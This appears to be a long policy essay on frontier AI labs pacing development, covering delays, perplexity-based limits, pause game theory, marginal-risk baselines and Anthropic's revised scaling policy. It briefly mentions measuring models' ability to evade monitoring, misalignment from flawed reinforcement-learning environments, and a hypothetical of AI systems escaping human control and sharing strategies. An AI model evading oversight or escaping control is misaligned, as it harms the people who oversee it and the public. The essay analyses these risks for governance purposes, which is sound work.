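Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 shows that a lab will sometimes delay a model alone, but it doesn't show that labs can slow down together, because OpenAI applied its own standards and asked its rivals for nothing in return.

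Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

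As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement, which METR's findings suggest is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

### A limit needs a unit

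On the same day, OpenAI published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards are hard to demonstrate and somebody other than the lab judges them, but Downes has a point if each lab judges its own.

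Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested a way to measure how close a lab is to such a limit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

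Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later stages of training mostly make use of it. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

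Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. A lab that couldn't improve its pretraining further might do more reinforcement learning instead, which he considers more likely to produce a misaligned model. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

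OpenAI's figures support part of Kaplan's case. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. It might work better now, because perplexity fell a good deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

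Labs also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. However, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The two chief scientists disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests measuring overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A follower outside the agreement strengthens the case for measuring capability after training. A follower that distils a leader's model could match the leader on many tasks with a base model that predicts text less well. A limit on loss alone might then stop the leader but not the follower, even if the follower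 had signed.

### How much of a lead is six weeks?

Berkowitz quotes Amodei's rule that if American labs slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The labs can therefore use their lead as time to work on safety. If the follower keeps its pace, a 93-day lead would last 93 days for a lab that stops completely, 186 days for one at half speed, and 465 days for one at 80% of full speed.

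Six weeks uses up more of the budget when the lead is smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, suggests that a leading country might be four to eight months ahead of its follower. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a more hopeful scenario from Anthropic, in which the United States tightens its chip controls, acts against distillation and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months.

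| Lead | What it measures | Share that six weeks would use |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | How long K3.1 Pro had trailed closed models by 3 December, from Raschka's index | 45% |
| 6 months | The middle of the AI Futures Project's range | 23% |
| 12 months | The low end of Anthropic's hopeful scenario | 12% |

The 93-day figure excludes anything the American labs have not released. The twelve-month figure is a forecast that depends on new policies. Estimates based on computing power also tend to give long lags. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, equates America's tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. In the simplified calculation earlier, a tenfold disadvantage also put the follower a year behind, but distillation cut the lag to 4.8 months.

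Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could lose customers to them long before a Chinese developer caught up.

A six-week delay may also shorten a lab's lead in capabilities by much less than six weeks. Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model and continued its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is 2% to 3% of a 93-day lead. The sales lead could still shrink by the full six weeks if the next model reaches customers that much later.

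The waiting period slows the lab in a different way, because the lab keeps using its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In two weeks with the old model, the lab does as much research as it could have in 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses 2.3 days. It loses more when the new model is a bigger improvement, and it loses time again with every new model.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That delay to white-collar automation would use up a 93-day lead if followers kept their pace.

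### When the follower needs the leader

Followers may not keep their pace, because those that learn from the leader's models slow down as they run out of things to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about two rival countries, therefore distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today.

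In Gan's simplest version, the follower advances by an amount a each month through its own research. It also closes a share δ of the remaining gap G by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's initial gains from diffusion to its gains from its own research. A follower that kept pace before the stop had a calendar lag of G₀ / (a + δG₀), so the catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times that lag. If diffusion initially supplies half of the follower's progress, u is 1 and catching up takes about 1.4 times the lag. If it supplies 80%, u is 4 and catching up takes twice the lag.

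Applying this formula to a 93-day lag gives the figures below. The last column shows how much of the capability gap the follower closes if the leader stops completely for six weeks.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Six weeks as a share of it | Gap closed in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 129 days | 33% | 40% |
| 80% | 187 days | 22% | 38% |

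If the leading lab stops, a follower that learns from its work takes much longer to overtake it than an independent follower would, but this helps the leader less if the pause is short. The dependent follower slows down mainly towards the end, when it has little left to learn, so in the first six weeks it closes almost as much of the gap as an independent one would. A lab that plans to resume after six weeks shouldn't rely on the full catch-up time to judge how long it can pause.

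How much open-weight developers learn from the leading labs is uncertain. *America First* argues that if American labs slowed down, open models elsewhere would very plausibly slow too. But Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro only 52 days after the closed model it matched came out, which suggests that Moonshot can make a good deal of progress alone. The effect also depends on what a lab delays, because withholding a finished model keeps its outputs from distillers, while postponing the training of the next model leaves the current one on sale for them to learn from.

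A slowdown can also backfire if the outsider keeps racing. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves, and a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for a year near the start and works on safety, the risk falls to 29%. But the risk rises from 80% to 87% if the leader must always do its research with models that are some months old, and to 97% if the leader's monthly risk is capped.

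These rules slow the leader most when its models are most dangerous, which lets the follower narrow the gap at the worst time. A rule that makes researchers wait before using a new model resembles Anthropic's, though Anthropic's wait is two weeks instead of months. The percentages come from a scenario that assumes an enormous initial risk and assumes that the danger ends when one country completes its development. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the leader's year-long pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The order in which a lab spends its budget may therefore matter as much as the budget's size.

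### Why a joint pause could wear out

Gan's main result is about both countries pausing together. If each country stops making its AI more capable, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a country that cheated could advance faster in the second year of a pause than in the first. The follower starts six months behind. If it started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond. If it started a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

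Gan then works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it within the response time, w months, the rival restarts and both countries get 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

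2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) + 3.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Together the two conditions require a response time of at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response time | Each country's result after paying for monitoring |
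|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, each lab would get less from the agreement than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so the agreement is no longer worth having. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, or until month 25.5 if the follower had to match the leader's safety research. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would start.

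In this game, an agreement can succeed even if inspectors would discover only about 32% of secret programmes in time. That is enough to deter a country that weighs average results, but the other country is badly exposed if it has misjudged its rival.

The date is much less certain than the direction. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and says that no evidence guides the most important ones. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that overtaking the paused leader brings a decisive advantage, although in the full model the leader would still finish first after restarting. With the scenario's own, much higher risk of catastrophe, an agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart one, so threatening to do so wouldn't deter anybody. But if both sides keep adding compute, a secret programme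 always gets faster during the pause. Capping chips as well as research would slow or stop that acceleration.

One part of Gan's analysis of two countries applies quite well to frontier labs. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too quick for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but halving that cost would make one possible. American frontier labs are closer to equals than Gan's two countries, so an agreement between them needs cheap and rapid checks. Evaluators with company laptops and access badges might provide those more easily than inspectors in a foreign country.

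### Too short, or too convenient?

The AI Futures Project supports the evaluators, the waiting period and the government's power to block a dangerous model, but thinks the plan is too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed, it would want research to resume as slowly as possible without losing.

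Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. He hopes that steady safety work can make the risks very small, and he wants to protect the American lead with export controls while seeking agreement with China. ABC News reports that he argues slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, although he finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

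The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. If one more year would solve most of the problem, the lead might just be long enough, going by the larger estimates. If it takes five years, even the largest estimate is too short, and Gan's calculation suggests that even a treaty would need better monitoring or limits on compute to last that long. I think Lifland is right that a domestic slowdown can't guarantee safety on its own, but the months it provides are still worth using for alignment work.

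Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks said, their appeals would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Anthropic partly met that challenge by delaying before any law required it. But if the delay set Anthropic back by only two or three days of progress, it is weak evidence of sincerity.

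The suspicion that rules are meant to shut out competitors fits some proposals better than others. A limit on the most capable models would be a poor way to do that, because it restricts the leaders first and lets followers get closer. Mandatory audits and licensed testers are more suspect, because small developers would find them harder to afford. Whether such rules favour the large labs depends on how capable a model must be before the rules apply to it.

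Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could be one. Regulators would have some reason to worry even if the labs were sincere, because slowing down together can be profitable without making anyone safer. In the release game from the depreciation study, two labs that maximized their joint profit made four releases a year instead of six when releases were cheapest.

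Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman thinks OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. The labs face less legal risk if each adopts a limit independently, as Pachocki proposes, or if a law imposes the same limit on all of them. But a lab that acts independently can't be sure its rivals will follow, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. By late November, the labs had agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Government involvement may make cooperation easier, but an accord on standards isn't an agreement to limit the pace of development.

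A pledge without penalties may not change much. Anthropic's waiting period is an experiment, and the phrase "advances the frontier" leaves room for judgement about which models count. Amodei relies partly on recruitment to spread good practice. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race at the frontier to have this influence, and that its racing encourages others to race.

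The frontier didn't visibly slow in the weeks after the September pledges. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored above Epoch's earlier trend, though Anthropic may have done much of the work before Amodei's essay. The waiting period offers a clearer test than release dates. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days, and publish what they found.

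## Should risk be judged release by release or across all developers?

Labs that agree to slow down still have to decide whether each finished model is safe enough to release, and the answer depends on what they compare it with. If people can already download an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, withholding the new one may prevent very little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the total danger from their models can keep growing even though no single release looks reckless.

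### What one release adds

Marginal risk is the risk, large or small, that a release adds to a stated baseline. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford-led paper from 2024. They asked how much more harm people could do with an open model than with closed models and older technology such as the internet.

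Suppose researchers ask 100 beginners to plan a cyberattack. Ten produce a workable plan using only the internet, 14 with the best model already on sale, and 15 with a new model. A developer deciding whether to release this one model needs to know how many people withholding it would stop, which here is one, because the other 14 would succeed anyway.

Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally a sensible measure, because catastrophes are rare and nobody can put a reliable probability on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for dangers that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as cyberattacks. It adds that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths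 from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented test, the new model adds one successful attacker compared with the best existing model and five compared with the internet alone. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI and a post-AI baseline as a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

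### Ten releases of one point each

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year before modern AI. Ten developers then release models in turn, each a little more capable than the last, and each release raises the chance by one percentage point. A rule forbids any release that adds more than two points.

| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe afterwards | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the pre-AI baseline |
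|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten releases pass if the baseline includes every model already out, even though together they raise the total risk by ten points. At the recent pace of one frontier release every 51 days, ten releases would take about 17 months. With the pre-AI baseline, the rule stops the third release.

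Developers can satisfy the latest baseline even more easily by taking small steps. A model that adds five points at once would fail, but its developer could release five successive versions that add one point each, because the rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can therefore rise unnoticed, and contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, which mostly judge risk against a stable baseline.

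The pre-AI baseline has a different fault. Suppose an eleventh developer builds a model identical to the tenth developer's, and attackers only ever use the most capable model they can get. The new model adds no danger to what already exists, but the rule forbids it because it adds ten points compared with a world without AI. Refusing it would help only if somebody also withdrew the tenth model, which is impossible if that model has open weights. The pre-AI baseline can show that total risk is too high, but not which release to refuse in order to lower it. Developers could publish both figures, since one measures total risk and the other measures how much a release adds.

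### Anthropic's change of mind

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks, moving from judging its own releases separately to considering risk across all developers. Earlier versions implied that it would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and pause if it couldn't. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that because, from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

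The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that developers protect their model weights even against well-funded government attackers once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, but it doesn't promise to reach that level of security by itself. At that point, it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search those records for threats.

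Anthropic's older promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version, from 2023. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless. The new policy keeps existing protections in place but starts from a lower level of safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

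Anthropic also set conditions on its own use of the marginal risk argument. If it believes that the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The trust is an oversight body that can also demand outside reviews. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

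These conditions make the argument more visible, though Anthropic decides whether marginal risk played a major role. Anthropic hardly needed the argument when it assessed automated research in its August risk report. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low.

### When a lead obliges Anthropic to wait

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. This requirement applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The quoted wording is from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

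| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
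| One is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No duty to delay |

The last row covers cases where neither duty applies. It isn't in the policy, but it describes the ordinary state of the AI industry, in which American frontier labs are close rivals and know little about one another's safeguards. Both duties also require good evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no obligation to wait if it is unsure about them.

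Open-weight developers can also remove Anthropic's duty to delay by catching up quickly. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead" in months. If "soon" means within six months, and an open-weight developer can match any new Anthropic model within four, Anthropic's lead never requires it to delay, however far ahead of OpenAI and Google it gets.

It is unclear whether the duties could already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. A leading developer's duty also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop",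 but the company hasn't told investors which future model it means or when to expect it. It says it is still working out what meeting the threshold implies.

Anthropic can still stop when nothing requires it to, and its policy says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security work could keep up.

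### How other companies use the comparison

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies of this kind. Williams and colleagues found that at least six, including Anthropic, considered rivals' models in some way. The table shows the other five policies as they stood then, and any of these companies may have revised its policy since.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
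|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | How strongly it protects its model weights |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as dangerously capable |
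| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing a safeguard. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable protection. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Finally, it must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

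Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. In February 2025 it had also written that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

Meta's critical threshold is the easiest to avoid meeting. A model meets it only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model meets the threshold, because attackers could use the other one. Once somebody publishes an open-weight model that enables a particular attack, no later model of equal ability can meet the threshold for that attack. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the threshold in practice.

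Comparison with existing tools also helps determine which dangers these policies cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a danger deserves special attention when a frontier model does more than replace a similarly effective tool.

### When a weaker rival makes no difference

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their 2025 clauses by arguing that once a rival's unprotected model is available, strict safeguards on their own models can do little to reduce the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, when the two models are equally capable, this argument holds for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

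Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack. An unprotected open-weight model could help them, but only 40 know about it and can run it. An equally capable and much better-known closed model has safeguards that block all 100. If its developer removes those safeguards because the open-weight model exists, the number of attackers with help rises from 40 to 100. The number stays the same only if all 100 could already use the open-weight model. Even then, each model might be better at a different stage of the attack, so attackers with both could do more than with either alone.

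The case for comparing a closed model with open ones is strongest for theft. If anybody can download an equally good model, a thief gains little by stealing the closed model's weights, so expensive protection against theft prevents little harm. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow this comparison for security measures. But a lab's newest model is usually better than anything people can download, so its weights are worth stealing until open models catch up.

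The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards gives dangerously bad medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year. A small developer with 10 million users would cause 100 such cases a year. If a larger rival with 90 million users dropped the same safeguards to match, it would cause another 900, even though an unsafe chatbot was already available.

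Dangers from systems that escape human control can add up in a similar way. If two unsafe systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the probability that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make them more dangerous together than separately.

A company also has to judge its rivals accurately before it relaxes its own safeguards. It may overestimate a rival's model because the rival exaggerated the model's abilities, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because some of them are secret. Even its own models are hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Companies are likely to err toward seeing rivals as dangerous and careless, because that gives them a reason to spend less on safeguards.

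Open-weight models remove some of this uncertainty. Outsiders can test them directly, as the British and American government centres did with Kimi K3, and can assume that attackers could fine-tune away the built-in safeguards. A closed lab that wants to relax its own safeguards will therefore have its best evidence in a rival's open-weight model, but it would still have to show that attackers could easily run the model or find a company that hosts it.

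### A sudden drop or a slow slide

Even companies that judge their rivals correctly can weaken one another's standards. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the rest quickly follow to stay competitive.

Suppose every lab blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and then one lab cuts its rate to 50%. A rival that only has to stay more protective than that lab can cut its own rate to 51%. The share of dangerous requests that the rival fails to block then rises from 5% to 49%, almost tenfold. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

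Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose two labs each block 95% of dangerous requests, and each considers it harmless to be one point below the other. They take turns weakening their safeguards to one point below their rival's, and after ten cuts the weaker lab blocks only 85%. Three times as many dangerous requests now get through to its model, though no single cut exceeded two points. A rule that each lab must stay above its rival would have prevented the first cut. But nobody can measure safeguards to within a point, so a lab could fall behind while believing it was still ahead.

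Comparing a company with its competitors can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues describe a principle from European transport regulation that new systems must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Anthropic's policy contains a mild version of this. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

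### Does a careful lab do more good by staying?

Anthropic's argument for continuing depends on what other labs would do without it. Suppose a careful lab's models add one point of risk and its careless rivals' models add five, for a total of six. If the careful lab pauses, its point disappears, but the rivals may hire its staff, win its customers and lose a source of safety research that they could have copied. The pause raises total risk if the rivals' risk grows from five points to seven, but lowers it if their risk grows only to 5.5.

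The careful lab should therefore stay only if its presence lowers the risk from everyone else by more than its own models add. Nobody has measured this effect. If the careful lab left, the risk from its rivals might even fall below the original five points, provided they are mostly followers that distil its models.

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He adds that when many people can build AI, how they build it matters enormously. This is a good reason to want careful developers at the frontier, and an equally good reason for a developer to keep its safeguards when a rival drops its own.

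Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has publicly defended the new version. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that the retreat from implied promises to pause is the rewrite's biggest change, but believes that sufficient regulation looks unlikely and that no lab can currently reach the highest levels of security. A company that keeps such a promise anyway will be tempted to convince itself that its models aren't dangerous, because declaring one dangerous would mean stopping work or paying for enormously expensive security. A standard that nobody can reach also gives employees little to work towards, so Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals it considers ambitious but achievable.

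A pause might warn governments more effectively than any report if the lab could show other people the danger it saw. Otherwise, the lab might look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A lab may well believe that its models are dangerous long before it can convince anybody else.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, and they value the new risk reports because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only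 internally. This is a considerable concession, since both also worked on the GovAI brief that criticised comparisons with competitors.

Williams and Freund still have serious reservations. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may copy the change without adopting the new reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. They add that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve this problem alone, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

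Trust in Anthropic is also an issue. Many people understood its old policy as a firm promise to pause, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. Anthropic's board can change the new policy too, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic makes money by continuing development, so its judgement that continuing is safer than pausing is weak evidence, even if sincere.

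### Small shares of a large risk

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a justification for dangerous work. People don't normally accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering others. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The critics are also right that judging each lab separately can understate the total risk. Suppose three labs each build a system with an independent 50% chance of causing the same global catastrophe. Two systems together create a 75% risk, and three create 87.5%, so each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 12.5 percentage points. Those three reductions add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of the total risk unaccounted for.

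The risk that another lab adds shrinks as all the labs' systems become more dangerous. If each system independently has a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe, two of them create a 99% risk and three create a 99.9% risk. The third lab adds only 0.9 points, which is within the two-point limit from the earlier example. Real labs use similar methods, so their systems would probably fail for the same reasons, which would make the added risk even smaller.

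Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. If only one mine had taken precautions, the worker would still have died, so each mine could claim that it made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

AI companies can add to the problem by including the future systems they expect from competitors in their baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company does this, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

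The marginal figure is still right for a lab that can decide only for itself. Stopping would lower the risk by only 12.5 points, and the lab may do more good by staying and working on safety. For three labs that can make an agreement, or a government that can restrict all three, the relevant figure is 87.5. Judging risk across all developers can therefore excuse a single lab for continuing while justifying strict limits on the whole group. Anthropic accepts both conclusions in its policy, which recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers. The third parties would decide which developers must make the case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough.

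## What can be done about risk that no single developer controls?

Even an overseer with power over every frontier lab couldn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because other developers reach them a few months later. Such an ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor requests, block customers and switch the model off. In June 2026 the American government effectively forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, as Forlini (2026) recalls in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K3 in this way once people had downloaded its weights.

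When an open-weight model reaches the same ability, people can use it in private and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken those safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

The lag is therefore the time society has to prepare. In cybersecurity it is about four to seven months, and a recent emergency gives some idea of how much defenders can do in that time.

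### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server.

The maintainers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes why they didn't fix it. Every solution risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness, the few engineers who understood that part of PHP were busy, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

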